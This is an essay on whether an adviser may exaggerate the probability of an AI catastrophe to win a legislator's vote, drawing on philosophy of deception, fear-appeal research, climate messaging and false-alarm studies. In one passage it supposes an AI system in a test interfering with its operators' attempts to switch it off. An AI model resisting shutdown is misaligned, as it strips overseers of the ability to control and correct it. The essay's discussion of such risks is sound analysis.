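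*Public Health Officials Should Almost Always Tell the Truth* (Samuel Director, 2023) argues that a state official may lie only with well-founded, high confidence that the public faces a very great harm, that the lie would prevent it, that the lie would do enough good on balance, and that it would work substantially better than any permissible alternative. Politicians who would never retaliate with nuclear weapons might meet these conditions when they say they would, because deterrence depends on it. James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, met none of them when he denied to Congress that the National Security Agency knowingly collected data on millions of Americans.

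Bok would also require the public to have consented in advance to some official deception. Director drops this requirement because a government that had lost its citizens' trust could never get permission for a lie that would save them. The objection is fair, but dropping the requirement leaves the freedom to deceive with the governments that people have most reason to watch.

Director is inclined to concede that a lie with a 10% chance of averting extinction may be permissible even if a lie with the same chance of averting a mild harm is not. This matters a great deal for AI because it means the adviser need not be confident that the lie would work. But the adviser still cannot show that the lie would do more good than harm, or much more good than an honest answer.

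Director also doubts that experts can predict the effects of their lies. To justify lying about masks, health officials needed sound beliefs about supplies, shoppers' behavior and long-term trust, and epidemiology covers none of these. An AI researcher likewise has no special knowledge of how politicians react to frightening numbers. A lie also works poorly unless other authorities repeat it. A legislator who hears from one adviser that the risk of catastrophe is 50% can ask another, or look up the surveys.

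The philosopher Stephen John disagrees with all three. He argues that honesty can mislead people who have false beliefs about how science works. If they think good scientists never disagree, an honest account of a disagreement may make them reject a sound result. In an example that Director quotes, a doctor diagnoses very well because she uses complex disease databases, but her patient credits her intuitive genius. If the truth would only confuse the patient, John thinks the doctor may be justified in hiding her method, although this is regrettable. Social Science Space's *There is a cost to being honest about science* (2025) describes a similar problem with conflicts of interest, which many people wrongly take as proof of misconduct. It adds that most people still think it is wrong to lie about them, and that such lies work only if nobody finds out.

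John has identified a real difficulty, but the doctor in his example reports the diagnosis correctly and conceals only how she reached it. The adviser would overstate the risk itself, like a doctor who tells a patient that a lump is five times as likely to be cancer as the doctor believes it is.

### Lepoutre's educational falsehoods

Lepoutre develops John's idea into a full defence of what he calls educational falsehoods. These are deliberate inaccuracies meant to leave the audience better informed overall, which the speaker does not flag and could easily replace with something more accurate. School physics is a poor example because teachers who present Newton's laws often say that Einstein's theories have superseded them, and pupils learn to expect this.

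A falsehood can teach by simplifying. A picture that gives the whole Earth a single colour for each year's average temperature hides regional differences but makes the overall warming easy to see. A falsehood can also exaggerate an important feature, as when climate scientists mask a disagreement so that the public will believe a well-supported finding. Or it can make something strange familiar through a story or a comparison to an everyday object. The greenhouse metaphor helps people understand that the atmosphere traps heat, but it leaves out the oceans and makes warming sound faster than it is.

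All three mechanisms contributed to the idea of an ozone "hole". In 1985 scientists discovered that the ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, had become especially thin above Antarctica. There was no actual hole, and an early paper used "decrease" in its title after a referee objected to "hole". NASA's satellite picture used one colour for each wide band of measurements. This simplified the data and exaggerated the contrast at the edge of the thin region, so the region looked like a hole. Few people had ever thought about stratospheric ozone, but a hole in a shield was easy to understand. Governments soon agreed to speed up the phase-out of the chemicals responsible, and the historian Sebastian Grevsmuhl thinks the image played a key part in teaching the public about the threat.

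It is not clear that anybody was lying. Atmospheric scientists knew that "hole" was a metaphor and often put it in quotation marks. Lepoutre concedes that the history is ambiguous and says his argument does not depend on it. Still, his most impressive success story is weak evidence that deception works, since the word might have been just as effective if presented openly as a metaphor.

He does not think such falsehoods are always necessary. They are more likely to be needed when the issue is complex and urgent, the public knows little about it, and other influential speakers are spreading misunderstanding. Where people have time, some background knowledge and a helpful press, experts can simply explain the issue.

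Lepoutre then answers three objections. One is that deception violates people's autonomy by giving them bad evidence, misdirecting their choices and using them for someone else's purposes. He replies that a falsehood that leaves people better informed helps them pursue their own goals, so it does not treat them as mere tools, though he admits that it still bypasses their judgment.

Lepoutre argues that people may forgive a deception that was meant to improve their understanding, and that honesty can also reduce trust. He cites a 2020 research review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, which found that publicising disagreement among scientists consistently lowers trust, while reporting a result as a range or probability tends not to. An honest adviser can therefore give a range without much fear of losing credibility. Lepoutre also observes that trust in science remains fairly high although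 scientists already mask disagreement, but this is weak evidence because people cannot resent a deception they have not noticed.

The remaining objection is that the public cannot hold experts to account for falsehoods that experts do not admit. Lepoutre compares this secrecy to closed-door political negotiations, which many democratic theorists accept if there are safeguards. He suggests that scientific panels should have diverse members, and that a committee of policy advisers or specially trained, randomly chosen citizens could question the panels and expose abuses. Such a committee might restrain the experts, but everyone would also learn from its existence that the experts sometimes lie.

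He ends with three conditions. People must learn more from the falsehood than it hides from them. There must be no honest way to achieve the same benefit, and whether one exists depends on the four circumstances above. The experts who tell the falsehood must not be the only judges of whether it qualifies.

### Applying the conditions to AI risk

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The matter is complex | Met | Even specialists cannot agree on how large the risk is. |
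| The audience knows little | Mostly met | Few legislators can follow the technical arguments, though they can understand odds of one in ten. |
| The issue is urgent | Partly met | The vote is soon, but the danger may be years away. |
| Other speakers spread misunderstanding | Partly met | Companies have reasons to play the risk down, but many sceptics are sincere. |
| The falsehood teaches more than it hides | Not met | The legislator asked for one figure and would get it wrong by a factor of five. |
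| No honest message would do as well | Not met | The adviser has not tried explaining why 10% is alarming. |
| Somebody else checks the speaker | Not met | The adviser decides alone and tells nobody. |

AI risk therefore resembles climate change in the circumstances that tempt experts to deceive, but differs in the evidence behind the falsehood. Scientists had measured the thinning of the ozone layer. People who believed it had a hole were wrong about a detail but right that the layer was becoming dangerously thin. Lepoutre ranks truths partly by how much they explain, and the thinning explains the added risk of skin cancer whether or not there is a hole.

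The adviser's 10% is a judgment, not a measurement, and many sceptics think it is far too high. If they are right, the lie exaggerates an estimate that is already too high. This error matters because the size of the risk is what the legislator wants to know.

The lie could make some legislators vote against their own values, because they may understand what a 10% risk means and think the bill is worth passing at 50% but not at 10%. A defender of the lie could say that the important truth is that the danger justifies the bill, and that saying 50% corrects legislators who hear "10%" as "probably fine". But whether a 10% risk justifies the bill depends partly on values, and Lepoutre says that experts who educate should go by the audience's values rather than their own. Legislators who have misunderstood the 10% figure need only an explanation.

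Hiding disagreement about AI fails for a similar reason. Climate scientists who hide a dispute over sea levels exaggerate a consensus that largely exists. According to John, dissenting scientists let a panel's claim stand partly because they recognise that it meets a high standard of evidence. No estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe meets such a standard, so anyone who says the experts agree on one is inventing the consensus.

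Lepoutre's defence works better for smaller inaccuracies about things people have observed. Suppose an AI system in a test interferes with its operators' attempts to switch it off, and the adviser says it "wanted to survive". This may wrongly suggest that the system has feelings, but the legislator learns something true and important about its behaviour. Even here, adding "so to speak" would remove most of the deception without any drawback.

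### Falsehoods that move people to act

The adviser might stop claiming to teach and admit that the aim is to win a vote. *Mobilizing Falsehoods* (Lepoutre, 2024) defends some falsehoods of this kind. Its main example is a speech that Frederick Douglass, a former slave, gave in July 1852 to mark American independence. Douglass praised the nation's founders as men who would never have accepted slavery as settled, and contrasted them with his degenerate contemporaries. He knew that most of the founders owned slaves, but many Americans revered them, and he used that reverence to shame people into opposing slavery.

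Some falsehoods used to rally people deceive nobody. Protesters who chanted "Not My President" in 2017 knew that Donald Trump was president. When a speaker does need people to believe the falsehood, Lepoutre requires a just cause, a moral benefit that outweighs the harm of deceiving, and good reason to think that honest speech would not move people as effectively. He also requires that other people remain free to challenge the claim.

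Whether deception is justified also depends on who is deceived. Lepoutre thinks it is easier to justify deceiving people who took part in an injustice than to justify deceiving bystanders, and hardest to justify deceiving its victims. Legislators and the people they represent would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe. An executive who knowingly hid a danger would have less reason to complain about being deceived, but the adviser is not briefing that executive.

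He is more lenient towards falsehoods that may come true because people believe them. If a speaker persuades one group that its rivals are trustworthy, the group's trust may lead the rivals to become trustworthy. A campaigner who overstates the chance of an international agreement on AI might help bring one about. By contrast, if legislators believe the adviser's 50% and pass a good law, the risk falls and the figure becomes even less accurate.

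Lepoutre is less sympathetic to organisers who play down a protest's dangers to people who already know the cause is just, since these people learn nothing in return. An official who understates AI risk to keep the public calm is open to the same objection.

Douglass also had critics, such as William Lloyd Garrison, another abolitionist, who condemned the founders for tolerating slavery, so audiences could hear the other side. Lepoutre expects such criticism to restrain speakers, because large falsehoods are easier to refute than small ones. A union organiser can exaggerate the chance of winning a long strike but will not get away with promising that it will be painless. This restraint is weak for AI risk. Published estimates vary too widely for any critic to refute the 50%, and in a private briefing no critic will hear it.

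The requirement of a just cause is the hardest for the adviser to meet. Slavery was wrong whatever the founders thought of it, so listeners who saw through Douglass's history still had good reason to join him. But whether a bill to restrict AI is a just cause depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which is the figure the adviser wants to falsify.

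## Estimating whether frightening or exaggerated messages work

An adviser who says 50% instead of 10% is betting that the higher figure will change the legislator's vote.

Psychologists have tested for decades whether frightening people persuades them, but this research doesn't test whether exaggeration does. An accurate warning can terrify people, as when a doctor reports a tumour, and an exaggerated one can fail to frighten them. Evidence that fear persuades people therefore does not by itself justify overstating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

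### A threat and a way out

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a danger to change what people think or do. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* outlines the extended parallel process model, the most widely used theory of how these messages work. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If it frightens them, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think both are true, they tend to act against the danger. Otherwise they try to get rid of the fear, for instance by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is making it up.

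If the adviser raises the figure from 10% to 50%, the threat looks bigger, but the bill looks no more effective and may look feeble. A legislator who thinks some restrictions on powerful AI systems could deal with a 10% risk may doubt that they could deal with a 50% risk.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was modest and varied a good deal with the kind of message.

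| Kind of message | Average effect, in standard deviations | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the recommended action works or is feasible | 0.43 | 92 |
| Does not say so | 0.21 | 154 |
| Asks for a one-off act | 0.43 | 82 |
| Asks for a repeated act | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses both how bad the harm is and the audience's own risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | 17 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | 21 |

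Some of these results are encouraging for anyone who briefs legislators, because a vote is a one-off act that a legislator is clearly able to perform. But the last row suggests that making a moderately frightening message more frightening doesn't increase its effect. The margin of error runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest gain or loss is still possible.

That comparison is the closest the pooled research comes to testing exaggeration, but it is not a very close test, because a message can depict more fear without containing anything false. In one of the experiments, on breast cancer, both messages stated that one in fourteen women would develop the disease, but the stronger one added "You also run that risk!" and stressed how many women die from it. The stronger message changed behaviour slightly more, by 0.24 standard deviations among 269 women. An adviser could similarly present an honest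 estimate of 10% in a more frightening way without changing the number.

Fear may be less effective in politics than these averages suggest. Some of the comparison groups saw no message at all, so part of the effect may come from being told anything about the subject. The participants were 23 years old on average, and most of the messages concerned personal matters such as smoking, driving and dental care. Only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society, and the effect in those was 0.24. In at least 194 of the 248 samples, the researchers measured the result on the same day as the message.

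Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire on average, but *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents argue that such messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases. Behaviour is also harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured behaviour, and in that study fear had no effect on behaviour.

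### Being effective and being honest

Many scientists who want to warn the public assume that frankness will reduce their influence. The climatologist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known description of this problem in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts and caveats, but are also human beings who want to make the world better, in this case by reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. For that they need public support, and so media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and to simplify, dramatise and say little about doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist must decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", he said, though he hoped that meant "being both".

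Critics have often quoted the remark as an admission that climate scientists exaggerate. In 1996, after the economist Julian Simon had used it against him, Schneider complained in the newsletter of the American Physical Society that these critics almost always left out the last sentence and the words about a bind. They also ignored his solutions, which were to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write at several lengths, from short editorials to whole books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them.

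Schneider's complaint was fair, because the missing sentence changes the meaning. But the full remark is still partly at fault, because a scientist who says little about doubts so that the audience will think there are none is deceiving them. Schneider also assumed that doubts weaken a warning, though the research review that Lepoutre cites suggests that scientists can give a range without losing trust.

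### Doom and the climate

If Schneider's scary scenarios put people off, the bind largely disappears. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that they can. Many people believe that the world is basically just and orderly. A prediction that global warming will ruin the lives of innocent people threatens this belief, and people can protect it by denying that the warming is real.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a study whose first experiment involved 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. The students filled in a questionnaire that measured how strongly they believed in a just world, then read a news article about global warming. The article ended with apocalyptic consequences for half of them and with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions, for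 the other half. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith in science.

In the second experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences. Some were given sentences stating that justice always prevails, and others were given sentences stating that it often does not. All of them then watched a video that showed global warming as a threat to children. Those nudged towards believing in a just world were more sceptical about climate change afterwards.

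Both experiments were small, and the first changed two things at once. One group received an apocalyptic message with no remedy, while the other received a less dire message that included one. The difference between the groups may therefore have come from the remedy, which would fit the theory of fear appeals just as well. Neither experiment tested exaggeration.

In a later and far larger test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The eleven ideas came from academics, some of whom joined the study. They presumably hoped their own idea would win, but the study tested every idea in the same way.

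One of the eleven was a "doom and gloom" text. It told readers that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that people who worried about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface" of the possible terrors. Its effects depended on what the researchers measured:

- Willingness to share a climate message on social media rose by 12.1%, more than for any other text or exercise.
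- Support for climate policies fell among people who had little or only moderate belief in climate change to begin with.
- Effort fell. Participants could pay for up to eight real trees by searching pages of numbers for certain combinations, and those who had read the doom text completed fewer pages than the control group.

None of the eleven exercises raised the number of trees in the main analysis. An exercise that made climate change feel closer to home raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a child who would read it decades later raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points.

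The texts and exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, some of the negative effects remained. They suggest that people who have just read about an overwhelming danger may see little point in planting a tree, as the theory of fear appeals would predict.

How far a warning spreads is a poor measure of whether it works, because a frightening claim can be shared widely while making the people who most need persuading less willing to support the policy. In a linked forecasting study, neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict how the messages would affect tree planting among Americans. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* also found that telling people their carbon footprint failed to change behaviour, even though major environmental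 organisations promote the method. An adviser who feels sure that a frightening figure will work may therefore be wrong.

### Warnings about AI

Critics often object that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". If the critics are right, even an exaggeration that persuades people could do damage, because other problems would get less attention.

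In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

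The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, people who had seen these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

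This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not stop individuals from worrying about other things. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time and may well neglect one problem while dealing with another. Rating AI as slightly more dangerous is also different from doing something about it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have failed to make people act. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. Their organisations also have an interest in being hired or funded to spread those messages. They had no obvious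 motive to find that extinction warnings do badly.

They offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death and react defensively to them. People also underestimate exponential growth, so predictions of very rapid AI progress sound absurd. Finally, people respond best to information they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

The explanation about death is the weakest. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the same theory about reminders of death and found support for none of them, although 89 of their samples had read messages that used the word "death". Extinction may differ from the risks of smoking, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred their explanations from other fields and have not tested them on AI. They also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, stirred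 the public. They answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many people still remembered bombed cities. This is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find afterwards.

In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about extinction came last overall, and even among people aged 18 to 24 they ranked only fourth of the six themes.

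A ranking like this cannot show that extinction messages do nothing, because the message that comes last may still work better than no message. Three messages are too few to represent a theme, and one odd sentence about an AI therapist was enough to lower the average for mental health. Picking a sentence in a survey is also much easier than writing to a representative.

Even so, the test is evidence against exaggerating the odds. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60% of people already say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet people rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. If extinction doesn't move them because it feels remote, telling them the chance is 50% instead of 10% won't make it feel much closer.

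Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reached a more hopeful conclusion in a pilot study on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk, ranging from a summary of expert opinion to a story about humans gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. The story scored highest, but the differences between texts were small enough to be chance. The study also had no control group, 20 of the readers were Wilson's friends and family, and he asked people how the text had changed them, which may have encouraged polite answers.

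### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gave one group an accurate estimate and another group an inflated one. Vlasceanu and colleagues chose not to deceive their participants, so even their doom text consisted of claims they presented as scientific fact. Testing whether lying works usually requires deceiving participants, which may be why there is so little evidence.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit people who advise or work for legislators and describe the same bill to all of them. One group would hear an adviser put the risk at 10%, another would hear 50%, and a third would hear 10% with an explanation of why that is alarming and what the bill would do about it. The third group matters most because an adviser who chose not to lie could give that explanation along with the estimate.

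The result is hard to predict. People who hear 50% might feel more personally at risk, and messages that stress personal risk tend to do better. But they might instead dismiss the figure as absurd or conclude that the bill is useless. Nearly all the evidence on climate and AI comes from members of the public, and a politician may react differently because he or she has party leaders, donors and rival experts to consider.

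The larger gap is that the AI experiments recorded only what people thought just after reading a few sentences, so they don't show whether the effect would last until a vote next month, let alone until the next bill. The researchers also never went back to tell participants that the speaker had exaggerated the danger and ask what they now thought of the speaker, the bill and the risk. People who learn this might take the next warning less seriously, as they may after a false alarm, or they might forgive an exaggeration made for a good cause.

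The earlier calculation about the adviser's lie assumed that hearing 50% instead of 10% had a one in ten chance of changing the legislator's vote. None of these experiments supports that or any other estimate of this chance. There is much better evidence for telling worried people what they can do, which roughly doubled the effect of a frightening message. The adviser can do this while still giving the legislator the 10% figure.

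## Estimating what exaggeration costs in trust

An adviser who wins one vote by exaggerating the risk to 50% will need the legislator's trust again when the next bill comes up, and so will everyone else who warns about AI, including people who never exaggerate. The harm from the lie therefore includes every later warning that the legislator takes less seriously because of it.

### How far a warning should move a listener

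Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives a rough measure of this cost. Suppose a legislator has to judge many AI systems and expects 10% of them to be dangerous. A careful adviser warns about 90% of the dangerous systems and, by mistake, about 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, that makes 90 correct warnings and 45 mistaken ones. Two-thirds of the warnings are correct, so on hearing one the legislator should raise the estimate of danger from 10% to 67%:

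(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67

Another adviser warns about every dangerous system and half the safe ones, giving 100 correct warnings and 450 mistaken ones. A legislator who knows this should respond to a warning by raising the estimated chance that the system is dangerous only to 18%.

Even if missing a dangerous system could be fatal, a warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Over-warning therefore works best on people who are already willing to act on a lower risk. A legislator who restricts systems when the risk seems to be above 20% would act on the careful adviser's warnings and stop 90 of the 100 dangerous systems, but would ignore the over-warning adviser and stop none. A legislator who acts at 15% would listen to the over-warning adviser and stop all 100, along with 450 safe systems.

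Legislators seldom know an adviser's habits this well. Until they grow suspicious, they will give an exaggerator's warnings the 67% credence that only a careful adviser's warnings deserve, and the exaggerator relies on this.

### Why an adviser with an agenda ends up being vague

A legislator may know nothing about an adviser's record but still know that the adviser wants the bill to pass. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from such a speaker. Economists call this cheap talk, because the speaker faces no direct penalty for saying one thing instead of another. When speaker and listener want somewhat different things, the speaker can believably report only a broad range in which the truth lies.

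Suppose a system's danger can be anything from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The legislator wants restrictions that match the danger, and the adviser wants them 10 points stricter. If the legislator believed every figure, an adviser who saw a danger of 40 would say 50. A legislator who expected this would subtract 10, so the adviser would say 60 instead. No exact figure would stay believable for long.

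The adviser can still believably say whether the danger is below or above 30. A legislator who hears "below" will choose restrictions of 15, and one who hears "above" will choose 65, the middle of each range. An adviser who sees a danger of 25 would like restrictions of 35. Saying "below" makes them 20 points too lax and saying "above" makes them 30 points too strict, so the adviser truthfully says "below". If the adviser wanted restrictions 25 or more points stricter than the legislator did, the legislator could no longer believe even these two messages. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed can convey nothing.

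The adviser's exaggeration doesn't even make the laws stricter overall. Over many systems, the legislator's restrictions average 50, the same as if the legislator always knew the truth, but they fit each system less well.

Many people dislike lying, and many listeners are too trusting, so more information gets through than the theory predicts. But an honest adviser who is known to favour the bill should still expect some legislators to discount even the 10% figure, and can overcome this only by offering reasons they can check.

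### What false alarms have cost

Both calculations assume that listeners keep track of how often a speaker is wrong. Weather warnings are a good test of this because it soon becomes clear whether the storm has arrived, and about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

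For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of severe weather about what they did when they heard the warning, which casualty figures do not show. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although most earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no "cry wolf" effect. Yet respondents did not seem to have noticed the false alarms. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, when more than half the warnings in most areas were false.

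In a larger survey, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) questioned 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's record of false alarms did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the true figure was about 87%. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to follow the next warning and 38% said they would second-guess it. People may overstate their readiness to act. Nautilus quotes a resident of Carnation, a town in Washington State with a faulty siren, who says she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

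Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted cost $5,000 if it froze. A computer advised them when to salt, and between 53% and 68% of its warnings were false, depending on the group. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that the 354 students in the analysis trusted the advice more when fewer warnings were false. Their average rating rose from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale. But they followed the advice most closely when the false-alarm rate was in the middle of the range, perhaps because a computer that seldom gave warnings also missed more frosts. Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made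 no measurable difference. Lim and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, while LeClerc thought it was the first to produce one under controlled conditions.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) is the study closest to the adviser's lie, because the probabilities themselves were inflated. In each of ten imaginary seasons, 2,000 people in Britain received 500 points each, which they would lose in an extreme season unless they had bought protection. For one group, the forecasts often put the chance of an extreme season at 60% to 85% when it was really 15% to 40%. In the tenth season everybody received an accurate forecast. Among people who then heard a warning, those used to inflated forecasts offered an average of 305 points for protection, compared with 330 among those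 who had always had accurate ones.

This loss of about 8% might reassure an adviser who is tempted to exaggerate. People used to understated forecasts offered 349 points, which should worry officials who play risks down. Officials who hide a danger to keep the public calm may eventually make people more anxious than the truth would have.

However, the participants had been given a poor forecasting model and had no reason to think anyone had lied to them. People seem to care about the difference. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, some respondents described a reasonable precaution, others described an unjustified mistake, and one said of the forecasters that "they lied to us". Lost trust can also be hard to recover. In another of LeClerc's road-salting experiments, students who first received inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

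Honest forecasters can limit the damage from false alarms by stating the odds. An adviser who tells a legislator that the risk is one in ten has already said that the danger will probably not materialise. LeClerc's students made better decisions and were more likely to follow the advice when it came with the probability of frost, while slightly reducing false alarms had neither effect. In Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), students played 100 rounds of a similar game. False alarms hurt flat recommendations to depart from the usual choice more than they hurt stated probabilities, apparently because the recommendations sounded certain. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) likewise advises agencies to be open with the public, to limit scepticism about later warnings.

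### How long a secret lasts

Events alone are unlikely to expose the adviser's 50%, so an exaggerator has more to fear from colleagues.

Suppose an organisation decides to overstate AI risk and 100 people know about the decision. If each has a 0.5% chance of disclosing it in any year, the chance that nobody discloses it within one year is 0.995^100, or about 61%. Over five years, the chance falls to 0.995^500, or about 8%.

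| People who know | Chance the secret lasts 5 years | Chance it lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | 78% | 37% |
| 100 | 8% | Less than 0.01% |

The 0.5% is invented. The calculation also assumes that the number of people stays the same, that each decides independently with the same chance every year, and that one disclosure is enough to expose the secret. Colleagues who share a cause, though, may all be unusually loyal or all lose faith together. If they all have the same yearly chance of disclosure, equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%, the average is still 0.5%, but the secret's chance of lasting five years rises to about 31%.

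Other omissions make the deception look less likely to be exposed than it is. Staff leave and new people learn about the policy, emails leak, courts demand documents, and outsiders compare what an organisation tells politicians with what it tells donors. Sometimes the deceiver reveals the deception, as Fauci did over masks.

A lone adviser's exaggeration can still be exposed, though the secret looks much safer. If the adviser tells a legislator the risk is 50% but has told friends it is 10%, those friends can reveal the discrepancy, and they will have plenty of time to do so if no catastrophe occurs for many years.

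### Who pays for one person's exaggeration

The epistemic commons is the shared stock of trustworthy information and trusted sources on which public decisions depend. It resembles a common pasture, which each farmer can overgraze at the others' expense. A legislator who can't tell careful advisers from those who exaggerate has to treat them all alike, so every adviser who exaggerates makes the careful ones less believable.

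Suppose 100 advisers brief the legislator. Each is either careful or an over-warner, with the same error rates as before. If the legislator knows how many are over-warners but not which ones, a warning from any adviser should have the following effect.

| Over-warners among 100 advisers | Belief in the danger after one warning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 42% |
| 50 | 28% |
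| 100 | 18% |

The first adviser to exaggerate lowers belief in every adviser by about two percentage points. The exaggerator bears only a hundredth of this loss, with the rest falling on the 99 careful advisers. An adviser who weighs only the damage to their own reputation will therefore greatly underestimate the harm of exaggerating. As more advisers exaggerate, the careful ones may feel they have to do the same to get any attention.

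Critics of the AI industry already group very different speakers together. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that inflated claims leave citizens unsure what to believe. The article puts the warning Coxon gave when leaving Anthropic alongside Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years and Mark Zuckerberg's promise that people would soon work and shop in the metaverse. Safety researchers therefore lose trust because of claims they had no control over, such as Gates's about spam.

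Some listeners judge a speaker's claims separately. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's suggestion that humanity might be gone in five years, but accepts Coxon as a witness to what people inside the companies think. The more listeners do this, the more the loss of trust falls on the person who exaggerated. Honest advisers can help listeners do this by publishing their estimates and reasoning, and by correcting exaggerations on their own side.

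### Whether AI safety advocates have already cried wolf

Jones says that people in the industry have been announcing imminent dangers for years, partly to advertise their products, and that "None of that has come to pass." Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes their predictions less reliable. If these critics are right, legislators should already be heavily discounting warnings about AI.

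A prediction has failed if the event it described did not happen by the date it gave. Gates's promise about spam clearly failed, and so did Elon Musk's promise, made fifteen years ago, that a man would walk on Mars within ten years, but neither was a warning about AI. Jones says that people once called unimaginable AI risks imminent, and as evidence links to a news story about the extinction statement of May 2023, which gave no date for the risk.

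Many supposed false alarms were conditional warnings about what could happen if AI became far more capable before anyone knew how to control it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a false alarm before 2043. Critics also cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019, but the company was worried about misuse such as disinformation, not extinction. Calls for regulation are not predictions either, because people can support precautions against a disaster they don't expect.

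Advocates deserve some of the criticism. If a speaker can always say that the next system is the dangerous one, listeners are right to discount the warnings, as they would with an adviser who warns about everything. Some proposals have also aged badly. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended strict controls starting at a level of computing power that publicly available models had already passed. The threshold was poorly chosen, but it was not a failed prediction of catastrophe.

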